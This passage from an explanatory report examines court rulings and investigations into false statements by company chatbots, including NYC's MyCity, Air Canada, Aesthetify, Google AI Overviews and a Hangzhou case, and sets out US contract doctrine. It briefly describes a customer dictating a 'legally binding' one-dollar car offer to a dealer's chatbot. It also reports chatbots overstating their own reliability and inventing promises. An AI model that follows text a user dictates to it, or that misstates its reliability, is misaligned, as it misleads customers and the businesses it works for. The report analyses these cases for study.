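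Reporters from The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, tested the chatbot and published their findings in March 2024. It told them that employers could take workers' tips, that businesses could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Employers may not take tips, and landlords may turn away voucher holders only in rare circumstances. The city has banned businesses from refusing cash since 2020, three years before the chatbot launched. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

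BMW Toronto could settle its chatbot's error by choosing to overpay for a car, but the city could not have honored a promise that let an employer keep its workers' tips. Workers and tenants who had never used the city's chatbot stood to lose from what it said. The Markup documented the chatbot's answers but no cases of people acting on them, so the harm the answers caused is unknown.

Earlier that month, the city's commissioner for small businesses, Kevin Kim, had told a panel that an error like Air Canada's "can't happen to government". Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams conceded after the investigation that the answers were "wrong in some areas". He kept the chatbot online, and a spokesperson for the city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that the chatbot had already given thousands of people "timely,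 accurate answers".

The city also put a more prominent warning on the page, telling visitors not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice. It replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." The warning apparently never reached the model. Adding it to the system prompt might have prevented this answer, though not the one about tips.

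Over the following year, the city corrected some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it widened the range by adding material from 311, its general information service. That December, the New York City Comptroller, the city's official auditor, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors had asked the chatbot how a business should dispose of its trash. It answered that it had no information because it covered only New York City government topics. When they asked again, it gave a detailed reply.

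Small changes in wording also affected the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer to a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors worried that this would disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

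City officials replied that generative AI is not always consistent. The auditors suggested that the city's continual updates to the underlying data might contribute. Updates could explain an answer that changed from month to month, but they don't explain sensitivity to capital letters well. That sensitivity fits better with a search whose top passages are nearly tied, as the shop's two returns policies were. The model may also have varied its replies to the same passages. It is unclear from the audit which of these happened, and neither would explain why the chatbot said that taking tips was allowed.

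The city reported that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and had almost no hallucinations, but it had divided by the number of prompts its system recorded. The auditors divided by the number of questions people asked and calculated 84.8% to 92.7% accuracy for August 2025. Neither figure measures the rate of false promises, since a chatbot can also fail by not answering.

User ratings are even less informative. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 respondents left a rating, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors divided the 50 by the number of ratings and reported 71% dissatisfaction, while the city divided it by all responses and reported about 2.25% negative feedback. The city's figure counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied, and the auditors' figure covers only people who rated an answer, who may have been unusually annoyed.

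In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), he put its cost at around half a million dollars, and building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The audit's figure of more than $100 million covers the whole MyCity portal. A member of his transition team had brought him the newsrooms' reporting. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, 22 months after the first investigation.

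### What these cases leave out

Press reports favor striking cases, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. A chatbot that tells a customer that a period is 45 days instead of 30 is unlikely to attract a reporter. Fisher lists two other chatbots that made the news around the same time with responses that were funny but promised nothing. The parcel company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how terrible the company was, and Virgin Money's told a customer off for using the word "virgin".

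Calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of conversations. Sam may have answered a few hundred emails or many thousands, and Quinn may have priced one car or fifty. Without those numbers, no one can tell from a well-known failure whether the chatbot is usually right or usually wrong. The known cases also exclude errors that customers never noticed, and false restrictions are probably common among those.

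Publicity may also change how a dispute ends. BMW Toronto honored its offer only after CBC contacted it, and New York closed its chatbot after the reporting reached the new mayor's team. Customers who get no press coverage may be less successful, so these cases are a poor guide to how often companies keep their chatbots' promises.

The table marks a cause as "established" if the organisation confirmed it and the published details support it, and as "inferred" if the evidence suggests it but the organisation has not confirmed it.

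| Case | False statement | Outcome | Who bore the cost | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, 2025 | One device per subscription | Corrected, with an apology and refunds | Users misled by the rule; the company, through refunds and cancellations | Inferred: the model made up a reason for the logouts |
| BMW Toronto, 2026 | C$27,162.79 for a used car | Withdrawn, then honored | The dealership, about C$7,000 | Established for the first offer: the chatbot took the loan balance for the price |
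| Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | A new SUV for one dollar | Not honored | The dealer, which lost its chatbot but not the car | Inferred: the model followed the customer's instruction |
| Small UK company, undated | 80% discount | Order cancelled | The customer, who lost the discount | Unknown |
| MyCity, 2023–2026 | Employers may take workers' tips | Warnings added, later closed | Taxpayers, and any workers or tenants affected | Unknown |

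## Rulings that held organisations to their chatbots' statements

Air Canada refused to honour its chatbot's promise about bereavement fares, so the passenger, Jake Moffatt, made a claim at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a single member decided the case from the documents, without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

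### The 90-day refund advice

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower fare if they sent in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

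The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule. The policy on that page did not cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and, by Moffatt's account, was told that the fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the deadline was discussed on the call. Moffatt flew to Toronto on 12 November, applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and flew home on 18 November. Because Moffatt applied before the return flight, the application may have met even the web page's rule for that flight, but the tribunal did not discuss this.

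In February 2023, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the conversation. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

### Five elements and several defences

Moffatt's claim did not name a legal ground. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which someone carelessly gives false information and another person suffers a loss by relying on it. The claimant has to prove five things:

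| Element | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling Moffatt a service |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's advice contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| The airline was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer had no reason to know which part of the website was right |
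| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

The finding of negligence has the least reasoning behind it. Rivers did not describe what reasonable care would have involved, such as testing the chatbot or reviewing its answers, and Air Canada does not seem to have offered evidence of any such work. A company that could produce its test results might have a better defence against negligence, though the decision does not indicate how much testing would be enough.

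Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Rivers read this as effectively claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the company was responsible for everything on it. The argument would have been weak even if a person had given the advice, since companies are normally responsible for what their employees tell customers.

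The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers wrote that the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. So a chatbot's link to the right source does not necessarily protect the company if the reply is wrong.

Air Canada said that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure for bereavement fares, but Moffatt had followed the one the chatbot described. The airline's remaining defence relied on its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers. It described the terms to the tribunal but did not supply the text, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. Rivers did not decide whether a clearly worded term could have protected the airline.

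### How C$650.88 became C$812.02

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false advice. He measured the loss as the price paid minus the bereavement fare, which he took to be what the flights were worth. Air Canada was in the best position to prove that fare but provided no evidence of it. Rivers therefore accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way, assuming the airline would have provided evidence of a different fare if it had any.

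Moffatt had calculated the loss as if C$380 covered everything. Rivers added the airport charges and taxes that a passenger on a bereavement fare would also have paid:

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Fare, charges and tax that Moffatt paid | 695.00 + 62.12 + 37.86 | 681.00 + 67.12 + 97.26 |
| The same with a C$380 fare | 380.00 + 62.12 + 22.11 | 380.00 + 67.12 + 58.13 |

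He found that Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, which left damages of C$650.88. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total award to C$812.02. Air Canada also tried to deduct a C$200 coupon it had offered, but Moffatt denied accepting it and the airline could not show otherwise.

The decision contains two arithmetic errors. The top row adds up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the reduced price of the outbound flight is C$464.23, not C$474.23. Both errors favored Air Canada, so by the tribunal's method the damages should have been C$670.88.

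### An unidentified chatbot

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots chose from replies people had written. If Air Canada's chatbot worked this way, an employee may have written the wrong rule or forgotten to update an old one. A language model could also have composed the reply, with or without an outdated passage in its prompt.

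The decision gives no reason to prefer any of these explanations, so it is not evidence that a language model or a document search failed. If the reply was a fixed script, it might not count as a hallucinated commitment, which has to come from an AI system. The ruling is useful for determining who bears the cost when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong rule.

### Two doctors and three specialist titles

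A later German case, which provides more technical detail, involved Aesthetify, a company that sells minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. They have their own reality show, according to *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a commentary on the case by the law firm DLA Piper.

On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and then in aesthetic treatments. It ended each answer by offering to book an appointment.

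Neither director had completed the recognised training for a specialist title in Germany, and two of the three titles do not exist there.

A week later, a consumer association sent Aesthetify a warning letter. It demanded €260 for the cost of the letter and a signed undertaking to stop making the claims, with a penalty for any breach. Aesthetify switched off the chatbot and had it reworked. The new version had an instruction in its prompt to answer neutrally whenever a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a specialist doctor, and a filter that removed the word from its replies. The company admitted that the answers had been false and blamed a technical oversight, but refused to sign or pay. The association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favor on 12 May 2026.

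### Where the titles may have come from

Aesthetify told the court that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's website texts and its answers to common questions, stored in a vector database. Vector databases hold embeddings, so the system probably used a form of RAG. The association said it could not know whether Aesthetify's description was true, and the court did not need to settle the question. Both sides agreed that the company's texts had never described the directors as specialists.

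At some point, however, the website had correctly described other doctors at the practice, some of whom had since left, as specialists in plastic, reconstructive and aesthetic surgery or in dermatology. The search may have returned a passage about one of these doctors, and the model may then have attributed that doctor's title to the directors.

The court did not make this inference, and the wording of the replies supports it only modestly. The real title includes the word "reconstructive", which both the customer's question and the chatbot's answer left out, so the model may simply have followed the question's wording. Confusion between doctors also doesn't fully explain the two titles that do not exist, since nobody at the practice can have held them. It is unclear whether the advertisement was still in the database in April 2025.

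Aesthetify argued that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the answers. That was probably right, but it did not help the company. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's case summary, the company would be responsible even if the chatbot had received only correct data. Under this reasoning, the clothing shop could delete every copy of its 60-day rule and still be responsible if its chatbot invented one.

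### Why the repair counted as evidence of control

German unfair competition law forbids misleading statements about a trader's qualifications. The statement has to be the trader's own conduct, and Aesthetify argued that an autonomous chatbot's replies did not count as its own conduct.

The court disagreed, relying on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a website that assembled contracts from customers' answers. The judges there had treated each contract as the website operator's act, although no employee helped produce it. *A chatbot gone astray*, by Härting, another law firm, summarises the Hamm court's test as requiring a company to be responsible for the tool and able to exert enough influence over it.

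Aesthetify clearly ran the chatbot on its own website. The court found that the company also had influence over the chatbot, because it had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter, which showed that it could set the chatbot's limits. The court was willing to assume that nobody at Aesthetify controlled individual replies or could trace how the model produced them, but it was enough that the company had decided to use the chatbot in that form. Hiring a contractor made no difference, because a business is legally responsible for the people it engages.

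The comparison with the contract website is open to question. That website combined blocks of text that people had written, and its operator could have read them all in advance, whereas no company can read every reply a language model might compose. The Hamm court recognized the difference but thought it unimportant, because both systems handle each request without human involvement.

The repair shows only that Aesthetify could suppress a mistake once it knew about it. Anticipating mistakes that nobody has reported is harder. The court considered foresight only as an alternative argument. It said that even if Aesthetify were liable only for carelessness, the company should have expected patients to ask about specialist titles, because people choosing a cosmetic doctor care about them and the company used them in its advertising. The court added that health care calls for particularly strict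 standards.

That is persuasive for such an obvious question, but less so for an unusual one. Härting warns that companies will often learn about a violation only from the faulty reply. Under the court's main reasoning, however, a company could not avoid an injunction by showing that it had no reason to expect the mistake.

The judges found the three questions to Aesthetify's chatbot neutral, and did not decide whether a company would also be responsible for a false answer that a user provoked with a leading question. Chris Bakke's exchange with a chatbot that offered him a car for one dollar would be a much more extreme example, since he dictated most of its reply.

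### Why consumers' supposed distrust was no defence

Aesthetify also argued that the false answers could not have influenced anyone's decision. In its view, people know that chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles on the website, which were accurate.

The court found no basis for assuming such general distrust. It thought many consumers especially trust a computer's answers because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that Aesthetify probably would not have put a chatbot on its website if it expected customers to disbelieve its answers.

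The judges cited no research for their view that people trust machines more, and attitudes vary with the subject and with a person's experience of chatbots. Their point about the company's choice is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the average customer believes. A business can't easily offer a chatbot as a source of information and then argue that nobody should have relied on it. Rivers had made much the same objection to Air Canada when he asked why customers should have to double-check its chatbot's answers.

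### The injunction and the possible appeal

The court prohibited Aesthetify from making the three claims. It threatened a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of the company's directors for up to six months, for each culpable breach. The company must also pay the €260, with interest, and the costs of the case.

No patient received any money. The association had to show only that the false titles were likely to mislead consumers and influence their decisions, not that anyone had booked a treatment because of them. The injunction was still necessary after the repair because German courts presume that a company which has made an unlawful statement may repeat it. Normally only an undertaking with a penalty removes that presumption, and Aesthetify had refused to sign one.

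According to CMS, the judgment was not final as of June 2026. The Hamm court had given permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because attributing a chatbot's false statements to a company raises new legal questions. DLA Piper wrote in June that the case "remains on appeal", but there is no public confirmation that Aesthetify has filed an appeal. In the meantime, the association can enforce each of the three bans if it provides €10,000 as security.

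### Google's summaries of retrieved pages

Sixteen days after the Hamm judgment, a Munich court ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with search results and link to the web pages they summarise. The case is relevant because the court had to decide whose statement a text is when a model writes it from retrieved pages. The overviews were not hallucinated commitments, however, because they made no promise on Google's behalf.

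The claimants were a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary. In January 2026, searches combining the name of their online shop with the German word for a scam produced an overview beginning with "Yes". It described the business as known for dubious practices and linked it to companies accused of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. It also listed the features of the supposed scam and gave advice on what to do. According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested the search.

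The Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. The first page the overview cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The court did not investigate how the error arose, but the most likely explanation is that the search found pages about similar complaints and the model applied them to the wrong business.

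The publishers' lawyer complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyer to an online form, which the lawyer then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. Two weeks after that, Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites. Under a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, a search engine is liable for the pages it lists only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It noted that the overview used its own words and structure and, above all, contained claims found in none of the linked pages. People also need search engines to use the internet, but not overviews. If the protection covered overviews too, the publishers would often have nobody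 to sue, since the owners of the linked pages would not have made the claims.

The court thought that Google could check an overview by comparing it with the pages behind it. A company can run essentially the same check on a chatbot's draft, and that check should have flagged the invented connection. The court also banned several claims that might have come from anonymous customer reviews rather than being invented, such as one that the publishers ignored written enquiries. Google had made these claims its own by rewording them, and it could not prove that they were true. A company whose chatbot paraphrases an unreliable passage could likewise be held responsible for a claim it cannot prove.

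Like Aesthetify, Google argued that informed users do not blindly trust AI and can follow the links. The court compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher can be liable for a front-page statement that readers understand on its own, even if further reading would correct it. The judges also said that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

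The publishers lost on two points. The court would not ban a claim that they worked with a debt collector, because the publishers had not disproved it and it was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it. The court also would not ban a statement about selling subscriptions unethically, because neither overview contained it. The court could not prohibit a conclusion that readers might have drawn for themselves.

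A preliminary injunction now covers the remaining claims, again with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had already replaced the overviews with text that warned against confusing the businesses, but the court thought Google might repeat the claims because it had not signed an undertaking.

Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". The court's reasons, however, would apply to any overview that makes a damaging false claim of its own. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, a Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that an incorrect overview could be unlawful, but dismissed that case because the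 summary was not false.

### Different claims against the operator

All three operators tried to distance themselves from what their systems had written, and all three failed. The legal claims were otherwise quite different:

| | Air Canada | Aesthetify | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Negligent misrepresentation | Misleading commercial practice | Violation of a company's right to protect its reputation |
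| Claimant | A customer who relied on the statement | A consumer association | The businesses that the statement described |
| Fault | Carelessness required | Not required for the injunction, but required for a later fine | Not required for the injunction |
| Remedy | C$812.02, including interest and fees | Injunction and €260 | Preliminary injunction |

DLA Piper suggests that the Canadian and Hamm decisions may be part of a trend in which courts effectively hold companies liable for their chatbots' statements even without fault (strict liability). This describes the Hamm injunction well but the Canadian decision less well, because Rivers required carelessness, even if he found it quickly. A company that tests its chatbot thoroughly and still gets a wrong answer would therefore have an argument against paying damages for negligence, but probably none against an injunction.

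The Munich reasoning may also apply less directly to a small business. The court stressed that only Google could influence the algorithms behind its overviews, but a clothing shop that rents a language model can't influence the model's algorithms. The Hamm reasoning applies to the shop more easily because the shop writes the system prompt and can add a filter.

As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision. However, AB 316, a California law enacted in 2025, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether others share the fault, so a customer would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

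### Compensation, injunctions and enforced promises

Compensation pays for a loss that a false statement caused. An injunction orders the company to stop making the statement, and enforcement makes the company keep its promise. Suppose the clothing shop's chatbot tells a customer who is not a loyalty member that a $120 coat bought 40 days ago can still be returned. The customer spends $6 on bus fares, and the shop refuses the return.

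| Remedy | What the customer would receive |
|---|---|
| Compensation for relying on the statement | Probably about $6 |
| Injunction | Nothing, but the shop has to stop the chatbot making the claim |
| Enforcement of the promise | $120 in exchange for the coat |

The compensation is small because the 30-day limit had already passed when the customer asked, so the false answer did not cost them the refund. If the customer had asked on day 20, heard that the limit was 60 days and waited until day 40, they would have lost a refund they could have had, and their loss would be close to $120.

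The tribunal awarded Moffatt damages for Air Canada's carelessness and did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. The decision can look like an order to honor the chatbot's offer because the damages came to roughly what keeping the promise would have cost.

The calculation of damages is also debatable. Rivers treated the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights, although other passengers presumably paid the full fare for similar seats. A simpler justification would be that Air Canada offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers who applied before flying, so Moffatt could have paid the lower price if the chatbot had given the correct rule. On those facts, Moffatt lost the discount because of the false advice, just as the customer who asks about a coat on day 20 would lose the refund.

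An injunction does not compensate people the chatbot has already misled. A patient who chose Aesthetify because of the invented titles would have to bring a separate claim and prove a loss. But the consumer association could act without waiting for such a patient, and the order protects everyone who uses the chatbot later.

None of the three rulings decided whether a chatbot's promise binds the company as a promise. A court in Hangzhou, China, considered that question and found for the company.

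## Rulings and doctrines under which the promise does not bind

In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese AI app about a vocational college in Yunnan, and the app told him about a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it still said it was right and added, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). After Liang pasted in details from the college's website, the app said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

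Liang took the suggestion and sued the app's developer for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the case, and neither side appealed. News of the ruling spread in January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025. As of February, the court had not published the judgment, so outsiders knew its reasoning only from summaries.

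### Why the promise was not the company's

Liang argued that the company had to keep the app's promise. For that he needed a declaration of intent, the term in Chinese law for an expression of someone's will to create a legal obligation. The fullest account, Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉* (2026), gives four reasons why the court found none. They apply unevenly to a shop whose chatbot answers questions about returns:

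| The court's reason | How it applies to the shop |
|---|---|
| An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot be a company's agent or messenger | Equally |
| The developer did not use the app to set or convey its own intentions | Poorly, because the shop uses its chatbot to tell customers its terms |
| Social and commercial custom gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise | Poorly, because customers ordinarily rely on what a shop tells them about returns |
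| The developer had never indicated that the app's output would bind it | Depends on what the shop's website says about the chatbot |

Only the point about legal personality carries over completely, and it is the least important. A ticket machine is not a legal person either, but its operator still has to honor the tickets. Under Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, a contract concluded through an automated information system binds the party that uses the system. That rule wouldn't turn every sentence in a chat into an obligation, but a Chinese shop would struggle to argue that software can never commit it to anything.

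The outcome also depended on what the app had promised. If it had offered Liang a refund on an app subscription, it would have been describing the developer's own terms, and the developer would have been in much the same position as the shop. But an offer to pay a user 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer has nothing to do with the developer's ordinary business. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a similar episode, in which an AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a date for signing the contract.

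### No fault and no proven loss

Liang also sought compensation for having been misled, which did not require a binding promise. The court classed the app as a service, so he had to show that the developer was at fault. Had the app been a product, the developer could have been liable without fault. According to *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026), the court thought product rules unsuitable because the app has no specific purpose and nobody could practically test it against a quality standard. The court added that the app's answers are not normally dangerous and that the developer can't adequately foresee or control them.

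A returns chatbot does have a specific purpose, and the shop that runs it can test it against the shop's three returns rules. The Hangzhou court's point about foresight is also much weaker for a company that knows what its customers will ask about and decides the right answers itself.

The court required developers to screen strictly for illegal content. For accuracy, it required only prominent warnings and the technical measures common in the industry. This developer had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and used retrieval-augmented generation. CTILS reports that the court would expect more from services in health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

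Retrieval is reasonable evidence of care for a general app, since it usually reduces made-up answers. It would be poor evidence for the clothing shop, whose chatbot could retrieve the old 60-day page. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG reads the recent Chinese cases as expecting more care from companies with more control and more commercial benefit, and the shop has plenty of both.

The claim would have failed even if the developer had been careless. Liang said he had missed a chance to apply to the college and had spent money checking the information and enforcing his rights, but he produced no evidence of loss. The court also found that the false information had not materially affected the decision about applying. By contrast, a shop customer who missed the real deadline because of a chatbot's answer could prove a loss with a receipt and a screenshot.

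### When software can make a contract

The Hangzhou court had little reason to consider how an ordinary sale works, because Liang was not buying anything from the developer on the disputed terms. US contract law is a useful comparison because it expressly covers automated sales.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, a person and an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no employee reviews the exchange. An electronic agent is a program that responds without human review, so the definition covers chatbots. But the Act leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, so a customer still has to show that a shop made an offer and that they accepted it.

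The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US case law, defines an offer as a statement that justifies the other person in thinking that their agreement will conclude the bargain. "This coat is $120, and you can return it within 60 days" probably meets that test if the customer then buys the coat. "You can still return it", written 40 days after the sale, looks more like a description of existing terms than an offer.

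The timing of the question therefore matters a great deal. These are the likely results for a customer who is not a loyalty member, assuming that nothing else on the website contradicts the chatbot:

| When the customer asks | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Before buying, and hears "60 days" | The 60 days may become part of the sale |
| On day 20, hears "60 days" and waits until day 40 | The shop may have to keep its word because the customer relied on it |
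| On day 40, and hears "Yes, you can still return it" | Probably no binding promise, unless the reply amounts to an agreed change |

The second result comes from section 90 of the Restatement. A promise can bind without a bargain if the person making it should expect the other to act, or hold back from acting, because of it, the other person does so, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. A customer who waits to return a coat because of a promise fits this description well.

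On day 40, the customer could argue that the shop agreed to change the original sale. Under section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, the customer doesn't have to give anything in return for such a change. But the change does require an agreement, and a chatbot that misstates the policy is not obviously offering to change it. The claim would be stronger if the chatbot had said "We'll make an exception for you," even if the model had invented the exception.

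Real shops also have checkout terms. If those terms specified 30 days and the customer clicked to accept them, a court would have to decide whether they overrode the chatbot's earlier answer. The Restatement gives separately negotiated terms more weight than standard ones, but a clause stating that the written terms are the whole agreement would help the shop.

### What the chatbot seems authorised to promise

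When an employee exceeds their instructions, US law may still bind the company through apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the customer must reasonably believe that the employee can act for the company, and that belief must come from the company's own conduct. The official commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents, so a court could apply the doctrine to a chatbot only by analogy.

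The analogy fits the coat example well. The shop put the chatbot on its website and presented it as a customer assistant, so customers can reasonably assume it is allowed to state the returns policy. They have less reason to think it can waive the policy, just as they might doubt a junior sales assistant who offered to.

The doctrine of apparent authority gives weak support to the customer who got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a $50,000 SUV for one dollar. A dealer that puts a chatbot on its website may lead people to think the chatbot can quote list prices, but not that it can sell cars for a dollar. The words "legally binding offer" don't help the customer either, because an employee can't create authority by claiming to have it, and the customer had told the chatbot to use those words.

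### Mistakes the customer should have noticed

Even if the software forms a contract, a company can sometimes cancel it because of a mistake. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the mistake must concern a basic assumption and make the exchange materially worse for the company. In addition, either the other party must have had reason to know of the mistake or have caused it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. The company cannot cancel if it bore the risk of the mistake, for example because it knew its information was incomplete and went ahead anyway.

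The one-dollar car is an easy case, because any buyer would know the price was wrong. The coat is nearly as easy to decide in the customer's favor, because many shops allow returns for 60 days and an ordinary customer has no reason to suspect an error. A customer who had just read the 30-day rule and kept asking the chatbot until it gave a better answer would have a much weaker claim.

BMW Toronto's buy-back offer is a harder case because it is less clear that the customer should have noticed a mistake. The chatbot offered about 36% more than the dealership thought the car was worth, which a customer could take for a generous bid in a busy market. But the offer matched the customer's loan balance to the cent, which might have suggested an error. Canadian courts have their own rules on mistake, but nobody had to apply them because the dealership decided to pay.

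The Hamm judgment against Aesthetify, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, left open who is responsible for a false statement that a user provokes. Because the case concerned misleading advertising, a ruling on that question would still not settle whether a provoked promise forms a contract.

When programs act for both sides, a court also has to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with trades on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market rate. A fault on the exchange had left one trader's program as almost the only source of prices. The majority considered what the programmer had known or believed when writing the program. They found that the programmer had not known of the other side's mistake, and held that the exchange had broken its contract with the trader by later reversing the trades.

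That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules. It would be awkward to apply to a customer's AI agent that haggles with a shop's chatbot over a coat, because the agent's programmer may never have considered such a purchase. A court might do better to ask what the customer knew when they saw the final price.

### What a warning can do

Companies often display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes". The best-known ruling to give weight to such warnings is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

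Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law required Walters to show that a reader could reasonably understand the statement as "describing actual facts" about him. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it that way. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had received repeated warnings. The lawsuit was also more recent than the model's training data. Riehl knew within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

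Walters had argued that users expect facts from ChatGPT because OpenAI offers it as a research tool, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. That is a fair objection to relying on a warning alone. But he would have lost anyway, because the court also found no proof of fault and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman concludes that a case this weak offers only limited guidance.

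The defamation ruling in Walters v. OpenAI may not carry over to a shop's statement about its own terms. OpenAI had no special knowledge of Walters's affairs, and Riehl, the journalist who received ChatGPT's false accusation, could check it elsewhere. A shop sets its own returns policy, so it is the best source for a customer asking about returns. Most shoppers also know much less about the failings of language models than Riehl did. The legal question differs too, because a contract depends on what a reasonable customer thinks the shop is offering, while the defamation claim depended on whether a reader would believe an accusation against someone else.

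Warnings may also become less effective in court as people come to trust AI more. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving warnings the same weight once people routinely use AI for professional decisions. Companies encourage that trust when they replace a staffed helpline with a chatbot.

LG München I, the Munich court that ruled against Google's AI Overviews, noted that the disputed overview contained no sign that its content might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. A clear warning might have made some difference, though probably a small one, since the court also rejected Google's argument that users could follow the links.

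Dai and colleagues describe a contrasting Chinese case in which a car buyer relied on the seller's marketing of automatic emergency braking, then found that the system had substantial limitations. The manual said that the system only assisted the driver, but the court still found the car unreasonably dangerous because it failed to meet consumers' safety expectations. That was a product safety claim, so it doesn't govern returns policies, but it shows a court refusing to let cautious wording in one document override a confident claim in another.

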